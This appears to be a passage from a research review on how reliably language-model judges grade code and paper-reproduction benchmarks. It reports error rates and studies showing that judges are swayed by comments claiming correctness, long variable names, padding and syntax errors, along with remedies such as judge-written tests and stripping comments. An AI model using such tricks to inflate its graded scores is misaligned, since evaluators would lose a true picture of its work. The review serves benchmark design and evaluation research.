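Judges of factual answers can also be strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of GPT-4o's answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that a human rater would have accepted because they were consistent with the facts, even though they left out detail. These figures give s = 0.85 and f = 0.03, and the two kinds of error almost cancel in the running example.

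The table applies each set of rates to the submission that truly meets 20% of its criteria.

| Source | Judge and work graded | s | f | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Typical judge, feedback on programs | 0.96 | 0.75 | 79% |
| Jain and colleagues | Minority veto, same feedback | 0.955 | 0.69 | 74% |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same feedback | 0.84 | 0.465 | 54% |
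| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Java | 0.72 | 0.50 | 54% |
| Crupi and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, Python | 0.46 | 0.35 | 37% |
| *ShellBench* | GPT-6.1 Sol, everyday tasks (sample rates) | 0.92 | 0.16 | 31% |
| *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* | Judge with reference answer | 0.96 | 0.12 | 29% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Legal answers | 0.85 | 0.03 | 20% |

### Judges that mark too low

One large study of code judges found them harsh rather than lenient. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,962 programs, each scored from 0 to 5 for how close it is to being ready for use. A 5 needs no further work. A program with a 3 or 4 works correctly but is badly written, one with a 1 or 2 has functional faults, and a 0 would be easier to rewrite than to fix. To get programs at every level, the team had language models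 damage working code according to set rules, for example by replacing clear variable names or introducing an off-by-one error. Tests then showed whether each program still worked, and an experienced programmer settled the final scores.

Wang and colleagues tried three judging procedures with each of two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. For programs with true scores of 1 to 5, the correct average was 2.94, but the six combinations averaged between 1.39 and 2.36, which is 20% to 53% too low. They attribute this pessimism to training on human feedback, which they think rewards models for pointing out defects. They did not test that explanation, and it doesn't account for the leniency that others found in models trained in similar ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also a judge in *Beyond Consensus*, where every judge missed at least 46.5% of the invalid feedback. Since the same model was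 harsh in one study and lenient in the other, the cause must lie largely in the task or the procedure.

The scoring scale probably explains part of this. A judge that deducts too many points for poor style will lower the average even if it never fails a working program. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the program works leaves less room for such deductions. The judges were bad at assessing style. Wang and colleagues scored the judges' verdicts with a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Most procedures scored 0.05 to 0.15 on whether a working program was also well written, whereas the simplest one reached 0.35 to 0.40 on whether the program worked at all.

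An average score also can't show the false-pass rate. A judge that gave every program a 2 would score 32% too low on average but would overrate every program that deserved a 1. The study's low average is therefore compatible with considerable leniency towards the worst code.

The way the team made its faulty programs may also have contributed. The team introduced every fault by deliberately changing working code, and Crupi and colleagues' mutation test suggests that judges notice such faults more readily than natural ones. The balance of good and bad programs can't explain the result. Wang and colleagues included a far larger share of faulty programs than the 7.5% in *Beyond Consensus*, and a judge with a high false-pass rate would inflate the average more on such a set.

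One of the three methods, CodeJudge, asks the model to list the program's faults before scoring it. Average scores were lower than with a simpler method that asks only for a score, falling from 2.36 to 1.71 with DeepSeek and from 1.81 to 1.39 with Gemini. Listing faults gives the model grounds to deduct points, whether or not the faults are real.

A tendency to find fault with code too readily could explain both results. A model with this tendency would mark down working programs. It would also agree with mistaken criticism of a student's code, and the feedback in *Beyond Consensus* consists mostly of claims that something in a student's program is wrong. Neither study tests this explanation, and it can't fully account for how judges behave, since GPT-4-turbo passed half of the faulty Java functions. A code development criterion in PaperBench resembles those Java functions more than it resembles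 student feedback or a scale of readiness for use, so the pessimism Wang and colleagues found is weak evidence that research benchmarks are safe from false passes.

### Differences between judge models

Judge models also differ in how leniently they grade the same work. Crupi and colleagues had models judge human-written Java functions that had all passed their tests, so a perfect judge would pass every one. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 28% of them, GPT-4-turbo 53% and the small model CodeLlama 7B 78%. CodeLlama's high rate isn't evidence of skill, because a lenient judge also passes incorrect code. Another small model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, passed 75% of these functions, but across all the Java code it passed 82% of the correct functions and 79% of the incorrect ones.

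Which of two models is the more lenient judge can depend on the judging procedure. Under the simplest method that Wang and colleagues tried, DeepSeek was more generous than Gemini, averaging 2.36 to Gemini's 1.81. Under a method in which the model uses tools and several judges then discuss the program, Gemini was slightly more generous, averaging 1.74 to DeepSeek's 1.58. Benchmark designers therefore can't choose a strict or lenient judge by model name alone.

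Two judges can agree on rankings even if one is more lenient than the other. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks from real workplace sessions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge. When GPT-5.4 scored the same text outputs, its ranking correlated with Sonnet's at 0.918. The correlation would be the same if GPT-5.4 had scored every output 0.2 higher.

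Human grades for 48 outputs show that the same judge can be lenient on text and strict on visual work. On 24 text outputs, Sonnet averaged 0.504 and people averaged 0.476, a gap that could easily be chance in so small a sample. On 24 visual outputs, which Sonnet graded from screenshots and page images, it averaged 0.492 and people averaged 0.666. Its ranking of the visual outputs correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.259). Zhong and colleagues describe the scores for spreadsheets and presentations as inflated compared with those for text, but that is hard to reconcile with an audit in which people gave visual work much higher marks than the judge did.

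## Credit for code that does not run

Suppose a research agent writes a correct loss function, but its run script crashes before training starts because a dataset is missing. On PaperBench, the function should still pass its code development criterion, since the rubric is designed to reward partial progress. Now suppose another agent's script crashes because its loss function is wrong. That function should fail the criterion, but a judge that only reads the code may miss the mistake. Both agents would then get the same credit for code and none for execution or results. A high code score with a low execution score can therefore mean either that the agent wrote good code but never got it running, or that the judge accepted bad code.

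### Which files the judge sees

Starace and colleagues give PaperBench's judge different material for each kind of criterion.

| Material | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files produced by the rerun | No | No | Yes |

The judge doesn't receive the log when it marks a code development criterion, even though the log may already contain an error message that identifies the faulty line. Withholding the log suits the purpose of these criteria, because an agent shouldn't lose credit for its loss function when a missing dataset causes a crash. However, this also hides crashes that the loss function causes, so the judge can find those faults only by reading the code.

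### PaperBench's scores by type of criterion

The original experiments date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the agents. The scores are still useful because Starace and colleagues report them separately for each type of criterion. The table shows some of these scores as percentages.

| Who did the work | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
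| o1 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, unable to stop early | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| o1, unable to stop early, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| People, best of three attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

Claude scored 21.0% overall. If we treat this as a weighted average of its scores on the three types of criteria, code development supplied about 20 of the 21 points. The team's explanation is that models can write a lot of code but struggle to integrate, test and run it. That may well be right, but it depends on the judge's marks for code being accurate.

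The same judge graded the people in the last row, who were doctoral students and graduates in machine learning. They also scored far higher on code than on execution, so the gap isn't unique to AI agents, but it was proportionally smaller for them. They earned 2.8 points on execution for every 10 on code, while Claude earned 0.5. Claude's code evidently ran less often, but we can't tell from these scores whether it would have worked if Claude had set up the run properly.

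### How accurate the judge is on each type

Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to test their judge. They collected partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original authors' code. The team graded every criterion by hand and compared the judges' verdicts with these grades.

They summarise the comparison with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall is the share of met criteria that the judge passes, so it is the same as the true-pass rate s. F1 is their harmonic mean:

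F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The o3-mini judge that graded the main experiments had an F1 of 0.72 on code development, 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on result match, while random guessing gave 0.45 to 0.48. Starace and colleagues tried five models as judges, and four of them did worst on code development, where the judge sees neither the log nor the output. They consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on code.

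An F1 of 0.72 doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or strict. In terms of the true share of criteria met, p, and the judge's error rates,

F1 = 2·p·s ÷ (p·s + p + (1 − p)·f)

On a test set where half the criteria are met, a lenient judge that accepts 90% of met criteria (s = 0.90) and 60% of unmet ones (f = 0.60) has an F1 of 0.72. A strict judge with s = 0.60 and f = 0.07 has the same F1. If a submission truly meets 20% of its criteria, the lenient judge would give it a score of 66% and the strict one 18%.

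Across all three types, o3-mini's precision and recall were both 0.83, which weakly suggests that wrong passes and wrong failures were about equally common. Those figures pool the types, so the judge could still have been lenient on code and strict elsewhere. The human-made submissions in JudgeEval may also contain different mistakes from an agent's, and Crupi and colleagues found that judges catch some kinds of bug much more easily than others.

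*Idea2Plan* (2025), a later study with a similar design, did find that judges leaned towards passing. It tests whether models can plan research. Two annotators graded the rubric questions for 30 generated plans, and a third settled disagreements. The best judge, GPT-5, reached an F1 of 0.937, but every judge made more false passes than false failures. These counts depend partly on how many criteria the plans met, so they don't prove that f was larger than 1 − s. The high F1 may not carry over to code, because a plan's text contains everything a judge needs to grade it, while a program's text may not show how it behaves when run.

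### How much of the gap could be false passes

As explained earlier, a judge that does better than chance can't have an average false-pass rate (f) higher than the average score it awards. Claude's scores therefore limit f to 1.8% on execution criteria and 0.7% on result criteria. On code development criteria the limit is 35.4%, which rules out very little.

The first two limits are somewhat looser in practice because PaperBench automatically gives zeros when reproduce.sh is missing. If submissions without the script accounted for half the weight of these criteria, the limits for the criteria that the judge actually marked would double to 3.6% and 1.4%, which is still tight. Code development has no such rule, so a submission can earn credit there without a run script.

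Claude scored 33.6 points more on code than on execution. The next table shows how many of its code points would come from false passes at different values of f, assuming the judge recognises 90% of met criteria.

| Assumed f on code | True share of code criteria met | Points from false passes | As a share of the 33.6-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 27% | 10.9 | 33% |
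| 0.25 | 16% | 21.0 | 63% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 27.3 | 81% |

All four rows are compatible with the published score, so even with the limit on f, false passes could account for almost none of the gap or nearly all of it. JudgeEval doesn't settle how much they account for, because even the judge in the last row would have an F1 of 0.82 on a test set where half the criteria are met, better than the 0.72 that o3-mini achieved on code. To narrow the range, someone would have to publish s and f separately for code criteria, measured on submissions by agents.

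### The code-only variant

Running a research agent's experiments requires a GPU and grading all three types of criterion is expensive, so Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev. This variant grades only the code development criteria, which cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to $10 per submission. It does not rerun the submitted code, so an agent loses no credit for a program that crashes unless the judge notices the fault by reading the code.

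The version of o1 that could not stop early scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. For o1, the two scores had a correlation of r = 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the full score. This relationship is weak, especially since code development criteria make up a large part of the full score. Noise probably weakens it somewhat, because an agent's results can differ greatly between attempts. In three runs on the paper about physics-informed neural networks, the same version of o1 scored 21%, 0% and 29% on the full benchmark.

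The PaperBench team describes Code-Dev as a preliminary, noisy indication of performance on PaperBench, but researchers still use it to compare systems. *ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a system for turning papers into code, uses the average Code-Dev score as its primary metric and ranks the system against several others. A higher score means that the judge found more of the required methods in a system's code, whether or not more of the code works.

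### Total scores and different weights

Researchers also still use the full benchmark. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time. Its tasks included three PaperBench papers, with requested times from five minutes to 3.3 hours, and it kept the benchmark's own grading. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 averages over 20 papers.

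It is also impossible to tell from a total score how much of the credit is for code alone. If a newer agent scores higher than Claude did, the improvement could come from experiments that now run successfully, or mostly from longer and more convincing code. A higher score also puts a looser limit on the judge's false-pass rate, f. A score of 40%, for example, would allow an average f of up to about 40%, almost twice the limit implied by Claude's 21.0%.

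Other benchmarks reduce the problem by giving less weight to code. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce physics papers, assigns 60% of the score to the match between the agent's numerical output and the published data, 30% to the code, and 5% each to understanding the method and completing the task. A submission with flawless code but no matching data could therefore score at most 40%, and it would not count as a success, which requires more than 0.9 on every part. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several scientific disciplines, also reports full success separately from partial credit.

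### Code that Python cannot read

All the uncertainty about PaperBench's code score comes from not knowing which code was really wrong. Syntax errors leave no such doubt. Python parses a program, or works out its grammatical structure, before running it, so a single unmatched bracket prevents the whole program from running. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, studied a case in which most of a model's answers had such errors and a judge still gave the model a high score.

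The study repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. It compared a small base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with two versions trained further by reinforcement learning, one with rewards for passing tests and the other with rewards from a language-model judge. In the first run, each model wrote 32 answers per problem. For the second run, Fetanat downloaded the released models and generated 128 answers per problem on different hardware.

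The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. It received the problem, a correct reference solution and the complete answer, and had to reply with only 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The prompt forbade any reasoning.

In the first run, fewer than 0.5% of each model's answers failed to parse. In the second, the rate was still 0.40% for the base model, but 63.04% for the model trained on tests and 66.90% for the one trained on a judge's rewards. Almost all of the failures had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, such as a loop header ending in three closing parentheses instead of two. Truncation doesn't explain these failures, because code cut off at a length limit would normally have unclosed brackets.

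Even with a correct solution to compare against, the judge approved 60.56% of the judge-trained model's unparsable answers. It approved 83.35% of the answers that parsed, so it detected some of the parsing failures, but 59% of its approvals for this model still went to code that could not run.

### Why several attempts hide the damage

The original evaluation used Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The table gives the second run's results, in per cent, for three definitions of success.

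| Success means | Attempts (k) | Base model | Judge-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge approves | 1 | 84.12 | 68.10 |
| The judge approves | 32 | 96.10 | 93.95 |
| The judge approves | 128 | 97.15 | 96.44 |
| The judge approves and the code parses | 1 | 83.92 | 27.59 |
| The judge approves and the code parses | 128 | 97.15 | 66.51 |
| The code passes its tests | 1 | 33.74 | 11.42 |
| The code passes its tests | 128 | 44.18 | 28.27 |

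With one attempt, the judge scores the damaged model 16 points below the base model. With 128 attempts, the gap in the judge's scores is 0.7 points, which could be chance, while the gap on the tests is still almost 16 points. In the first run, when nearly all its answers parsed, the judge-trained model had a Pass@32 of 96.67%, so the collapse in its code quality lowered the reported score by less than three points.

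A single mistaken approval is enough for a problem to count as solved. If a judge passed bad answers 60% of the time and its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of five bad answers with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. Real errors cluster by problem, which makes the effect weaker but still large. On 105 of the 421 problems, none of the judge-trained model's 128 answers parsed. The judge approved at least one answer on about 406 problems, so at least about 90 of the 105 must have counted as solved.

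PaperBench averages its runs, so extra attempts don't raise its scores in this way. The risk is greater for benchmarks that report the best of several attempts and for agents that use a judge to choose among their own drafts.

### What the bracket experiment adds

Fetanat could not find out why the downloaded models produced so much broken code. The files may have been corrupted, or the software may have loaded them incorrectly. The model trained on tests was affected almost as much as the one trained on a judge's rewards, so the results don't show that a model learned to fool its judge.

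A second experiment avoids this uncertainty by damaging sound code on purpose. Fetanat took 13,472 answers by the base model and added an extra bracket to nearly all of them. The judge approved 60.2% of the altered answers, down from 84.1% for the same answers before the change. After the change, Pass@32 was still 91.92% according to the judge, but zero according to the tests.

A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, made this error less often. It approved 30.4% of the judge-trained model's unparsable answers, half the larger judge's rate, and 81.6% of those that parsed. A more capable model therefore isn't always a safer judge. But both judges belong to the same model family from 2024, and a current model that reasons before its verdict would probably catch more stray brackets in a short function. PaperBench's judge writes out its reasons, but it has far more code to read.

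The gap between the judge's scores and the test results exaggerates the judge's leniency on code that parses. MBPP's tests expect a particular function name that the prompts don't mention, so a correct function with another name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names and had the base model write new answers, the model's Pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. This flaw doesn't affect the findings about unparsable code, because that code fails whatever the function is called.

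It is debatable how much a stray bracket should matter in a research rubric. A programmer can remove it in seconds, and the code around it may show a perfect understanding of the paper. A benchmark could reasonably give credit for the method and fail the execution criteria if it is meant to measure that understanding, but not if it is meant to measure whether the agent can deliver working software. PaperBench grades whether the source code contains a correct implementation, which allows both readings, so two careful judges could disagree about the same line.

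Some benchmarks instruct the judge to grade more strictly. The prompt in *SA-Bench* (2026), which tests the reproduction of papers in code, tells the judge to prefer lower scores unless the claimed mechanism is visible in the code or configuration. It also warns against giving much credit for placeholders, stubs and toy code. These instructions should help the judge mark down visibly unfinished work. But a syntax error such as an extra bracket usually occurs in code that looks complete, and the instructions don't give the judge a new way to find it.

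### Plausible code with logic errors

Logic errors are harder to notice than broken syntax because the program still runs but does the wrong thing. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) looked for logic errors in the cases a judge got wrong. Their benchmark has 1,800 tasks in six programming languages, and in each one a model fills in missing code. Hidden tests check whether the completed program works. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately rates each completion's relevance and helpfulness, for a total score of 0 to 10.

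Three annotators scored 450 of the completions by hand. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with theirs, which is good agreement, but the judge and the annotators differed by more than two points on 50 completions. The team sorted these 50 disagreements by cause.

| Direction | Cause | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Judge too high | Plausible code with a subtle logic error | 19 |
| Judge too high | More code than the task required | 12 |
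| Judge too low | Correct but brief documentation | 13 |
| Judge too low | Unusual but correct style | 6 |

The judge was too generous in 31 of the 50 cases. The 19 logic errors included loops that stopped one step early or late, operators applied in the wrong order, and references to the wrong variable. The annotators found these errors from the surrounding code, which the judge could also see. The 19 errors make up 4% of the 450 completions, but this isn't a false-pass rate because the audit covers only large disagreements and can't include errors that the annotators also missed.

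In a research rubric, errors like these could earn more undeserved credit than a syntax error. If a training loss uses the wrong variable, the judge may pass the code development criterion because the function looks right. The experiment then runs to the end and records its scores, so it also correctly passes the execution criterion. Only the result criterion is likely to fail, and only if the error changes the outcome enough.

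Kumarappan and colleagues also found that ranking models by judge score gave a very different order from ranking them by test pass rate. GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate, 43.5%, but a judge score of only 6.11. Mistral Medium 3.5 had the highest judge score, 9.22, with a pass rate of 32.1%. Some of this difference is legitimate, because the judge's instructions concern relevance and helpfulness, and a completion can help a developer even if it fails a test.

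That explanation is less convincing for some of the results by language. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 54.1% of the time in Python and 9.9% in C#, but its judge scores were almost the same (6.00 and 5.85). Mistral's model passed no tests in C#, yet its judge score of 9.26 gave no sign of a problem. Its C# completions also scored 0.00 on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers, so a processing fault may have affected the tests or the text that the judge saw.

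## Comments, variable names and length

In Kumarappan and colleagues' audit, the judge overrated 12 completions that contained more code than the task required. A preference for length would explain this, but so might other differences between the completions. Changing only a surface feature of a finished program isolates that feature's effect. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 programs, and all six judges it tested changed some of their verdicts.

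The programs are people's submissions to the AtCoder Beginner Contest, a series of programming competitions. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the team chose 200 problems and drew one correct and one incorrect submission for each problem. The incorrect programs run but give a wrong answer, so a judge can't reject them for a syntax error. The team deleted all the original comments, so the only comments a judge could see were those the team added. The judge received the task description and one program, without a reference solution or test results, and had to explain its reasoning before calling the program correct or incorrect. PaperBench's judge is in a similar position when it marks a code development criterion, though it has far more code to read.

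### Six changes that leave behaviour intact

Four of the changes add comments. One states that the code is correct. Another attributes the program to an expert who guarantees the result, and a third attributes it to a beginner who may have made mistakes. For the fourth, a language model wrote two or three comments that wrongly describe what the program does but use terms from the task. The fifth change replaces every variable name with a random string of 24 letters. The sixth inserts a function that the program never calls, taken from a correct solution to a different problem.

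The table shows how Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the Python programs. The last column applies its error rates to the running example, a submission that truly meets 20% of its criteria.

| Change | Correct programs passed (s) | Incorrect programs passed (f) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 45% |
| Comment declares the code correct | 88.1% | 48.2% | 56% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 55% |
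| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Comment credits an expert | 81.3% | 39.8% | 48% |
| Comment credits a beginner | 76.0% | 32.2% | 41% |
| Comments misdescribe the program | 68.8% | 23.5% | 33% |

The scores give only a rough sense of scale. The programs are short contest solutions, and the judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so a current model grading a research submission could have very different error rates. Without the added comment, a submission would have to meet about 46% of its criteria for this judge to give it a score of 56%. The comment thus raises the score as much as a 26-point improvement in the agent's actual work would.

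### Claims of correctness

The comment declaring the code correct made every judge more lenient in every language, though its effect on Gemini was smaller than on some of the others. Llama 3.1 70B passed 16.5% of the incorrect Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it, which would raise the score in the running example from 23% to 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false-pass rate rose from 19.3% to 34.7%, which would raise the score from 28% to 44%.

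An audit based on balanced accuracy would have missed this bias. Without the comment, Llama 3.1 70B was so strict that it passed only 49% of the correct Python programs. Adding the comment, which described correct and incorrect programs alike as correct, raised that share to 83% and the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.66 to 0.71.

Credentials had less effect than a blunt claim. The comment about an expert raised Gemini's false-pass rate on Python by 3.3 points but barely changed Claude's. The comment about a beginner had a more consistent effect, making judges stricter in 95% of the cases that Moon and colleagues examined.

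The comments that misdescribed the program had the largest negative effect. GPT-4o passed 86.5% of the correct Java programs without them and 59.8% with them. In one example, the judge based its reasoning on the false description and rejected a correct program for doing the wrong thing. In the examples for the two positive comments, about correctness and expertise, the judge's analysis was sound but its verdict was wrong. If these examples are typical, asking a judge for its reasons won't prevent the error, because its verdict doesn't always follow from the reasons it gives.

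Moon and colleagues did not test the kind of comment that probably matters most in research code, a description of what the code should do placed above code that does something else. A comment such as "Implements the paper's third equation" above a faulty loss function is both a claim of correctness and a false description. The judge relied on the false descriptions in this experiment, which suggests that it would often believe such a comment too, this time to the agent's advantage. An agent that believes its implementation is right can write one without intending to deceive.

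The later study *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) put the claims in the judge's prompt instead of in the code. Judges had to choose the correct one of two candidates, and the prompt included notes about them, such as that one followed an expert handbook or was a refined revision of the other. The study tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and one GPT-based judge. Several of the notes shifted the judges towards the favoured candidate, so accuracy rose when that candidate was correct and fell sharply when it was not. The GPT-based judge shifted most in a task about choosing correct unit tests, where its accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 62.5% after a note that contrasted one candidate's rich formatting and trivia with the other's plain presentation.

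These notes are a harder test than comments in a program. They appear in the judge's own instructions, which a model has some reason to trust, and a note that a candidate is a corrected revision would be relevant evidence if true. A research agent normally can't write in that part of the prompt, but the study still gives benchmark designers a reason to be careful about what they tell a judge about a submission's origin.

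### Variable names

Random 24-letter variable names raised Gemini's false-pass rate on Python as much as the claim of correctness did. Moon and colleagues repeated the test with names of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made Gemini slightly stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with their length.

Moon and colleagues suggest that the judge treats long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, meaningless names may hide faults. A reader may notice that *total* is added twice, but the same mistake is harder to see when the variable's name is a string of random letters. If the first explanation is right, the judge should pass more correct programs as well as more incorrect ones, as Gemini did. If the names hide faults, mainly the incorrect programs should benefit. GPT-4o's results in Java are closer to this second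 pattern, since its false-pass rate rose by 7.5 points while its true-pass rate fell by 1.7. Both causes may be at work, in different proportions for different judges.

Hidden faults can't fully explain the effect of length, because a random two-letter name is as meaningless as a random 48-letter name. But longer names also make the program longer, so this experiment can't separate a preference for long names from a preference for long programs.

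It is also little evidence about the names that research agents choose. An agent is more likely to write *policy_gradient_loss* than a random string, and a descriptive name works partly like a comment because it describes what the value is supposed to be. A misleading descriptive name might therefore affect a judge more than a random one, but none of the six changes tests this.

### Length and apparent complexity

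Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across judges. It raised Gemini's false-pass rate on Python from 36.5% to 43.2%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 36.9% to 32.8%. Moon and colleagues think two effects may cancel out. The extra code makes the program look more substantial, but a function with no purpose may also make it look less coherent.

The effect became clearer when they added more functions. They ran this experiment only with Gemini on Python.

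| Unused functions | Length of incorrect programs, relative to the original | Correct programs passed (s) | Incorrect programs passed (f) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 51% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 48% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 57% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 62% |
| 8 | 5.4 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 61% |

False passes did not rise at every step, and six unused functions produced slightly more than eight. With 200 incorrect programs, differences of two or three points are probably noise, but the overall increase of 17 points is too large to be noise. The judge also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. The slope s − f fell from 0.43 with no unused functions to 0.36 with eight, so the padding would inflate agents' scores and also shrink the differences between them.

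It is difficult to say what the judge was responding to. Every added function makes the program longer and makes it look more complex, a confound that Moon and colleagues acknowledge. It also increases the share of competent code, because the functions came from correct solutions to other problems. An experimenter could separate these causes by adding the same amount of text as blank comments, as trivial assignments and as sophisticated but unused functions, and comparing the results.

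The table contains one piece of weak evidence that length affects the false-pass rate. The programs with two unused functions were only slightly longer than those with one, and their false-pass rate was no higher, though this could be chance.

Research agents often write verbose code, which a length-biased judge would favour. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of model-written code, describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code grew more verbose in most runs. Instructions to write good code reduced the initial verbosity but did not slow its growth. The review suggests training as a possible cause. One study it cites found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement in reward when models learn from human feedback. Another found that a common reinforcement-learning method lengthens responses,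 especially incorrect ones. Neither study examined code quality. If the second finding holds for code, a judge that favours length would inflate the scores of incorrect programs the most.

### Whether newer judges still prefer length

Evidence from chat answers suggests that length influences some newer judges much less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the chat questions of MT-Bench and found a verbosity bias of at most 0.010, and below 0.005 for 17 of them. It concludes that this bias has shrunk considerably over two generations of models, but that the finding should not be assumed to hold for other tasks and rubrics.

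The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* padded answers on purpose and found that three of five judges preferred the longer version. On a scale where zero is neutral and positive values favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. In a second test, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o could therefore tell useful length from padding, while the other three rewarded both.

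Both papers measure length bias on tasks other than code, and their figures aren't directly comparable because they measure it in different ways. Together they suggest that which model is the judge matters more than how new it is, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than GPT-4o but had a much stronger preference for padding.

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compare judges' assessments of code with developers' preferences rather than with test results. They introduce a method called TRACE and apply it to 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The data consist of about 500 pairs of responses from each of three settings (code completion, requested edits and programming help in a chat), with the developer's choice for each pair.

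TRACE first has a language model list how the paired responses differ, such as in clarity or error handling, and combines this list with one from human annotators. A model then records which response in each pair does better on each item. A statistical model estimates how strongly each item predicts the developers' choices and each judge's choices. If an item has a larger coefficient for a judge than for the developers, the judge gives it too much weight by the developers' standards.

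In chat, the judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code. They preferred longer explanations, whereas developers preferred shorter ones with detail specific to their own problem. In completions and edits, the judges gave explicit, clear code less weight than developers did. In one edit that Mittal and colleagues use as an illustration, the developer chose the version with more comments, but the judge chose the other. Whether these judges prefer more text therefore depends on the kind of task.

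The study can't show how much this taste would affect a rubric. A developer may dislike a long explanation and still agree that the code is correct, and a judge that marks one narrow criterion has less room for taste than one that picks the better of two responses. Even the best judges predicted the developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, and people often disagree on these choices too. On a small overlap set of 30 examples per setting, a majority of annotators agreed with the original developer 67% to 83% of the time.

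### Asking the judge to write tests first

Moon and colleagues tried one remedy with Gemini on the Python programs. In the first call, the model read only the task description and wrote at least three test cases, each an input with its expected output. In the second, it received the task, the program and the tests, and reasoned about whether the program would pass without running it. The model could mispredict what the program would do. It could also have written a wrong expected output, which running the program would not fix.

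The judge's verdicts were less sensitive to surface changes when it had the tests. The six changes moved verdicts on incorrect programs by an average of 4.1 points, down from 8.4, and verdicts on correct programs by an average of 4.2, down from 5.2. False descriptions lost most of their influence, perhaps because the tests gave the judge an independent statement of the task. The claim of correctness still raised the false-pass rate by 6.7 points, down from 11.7.

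The tests lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. The whole loss came from correct programs, of which it passed 63.8% instead of 79.7%. It rejected slightly more of the incorrect programs, 69.7% instead of 63.5%. In the running example, the expected score would be 37% without the claim of correctness and 44% with it. Both are closer to the true 20% than the original 45% and 56%, but this is because the judge became stricter. The slope fell from 0.43 to 0.34, so its scores would separate good agents from bad ones less well.

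### Removing comments

A more direct control is to delete the comments before the judge sees the code. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, this would undo all four comment-based changes, because the programs had no other comments. It remains unclear whether judges lose useful information when honest comments are deleted.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of model-written solutions to contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed all its tests and the other failed at least one, and the judge had to pick the one that passed. Twelve judges chose correctly 71.4% of the time on average when shown the model's whole response, 70.3% when shown only the code with its comments, and 69.3% when shown the code without comments.

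Removing comments made the twelve judges about one percentage point worse on average, which Jiang and colleagues call a significant decline. Ten judges did worse, by at most 3.1 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 1.3 points and QwQ, an open reasoning model, by 0.5. If a benchmark's designers have reason to distrust an agent's comments, removing the comments seems worth this small loss.

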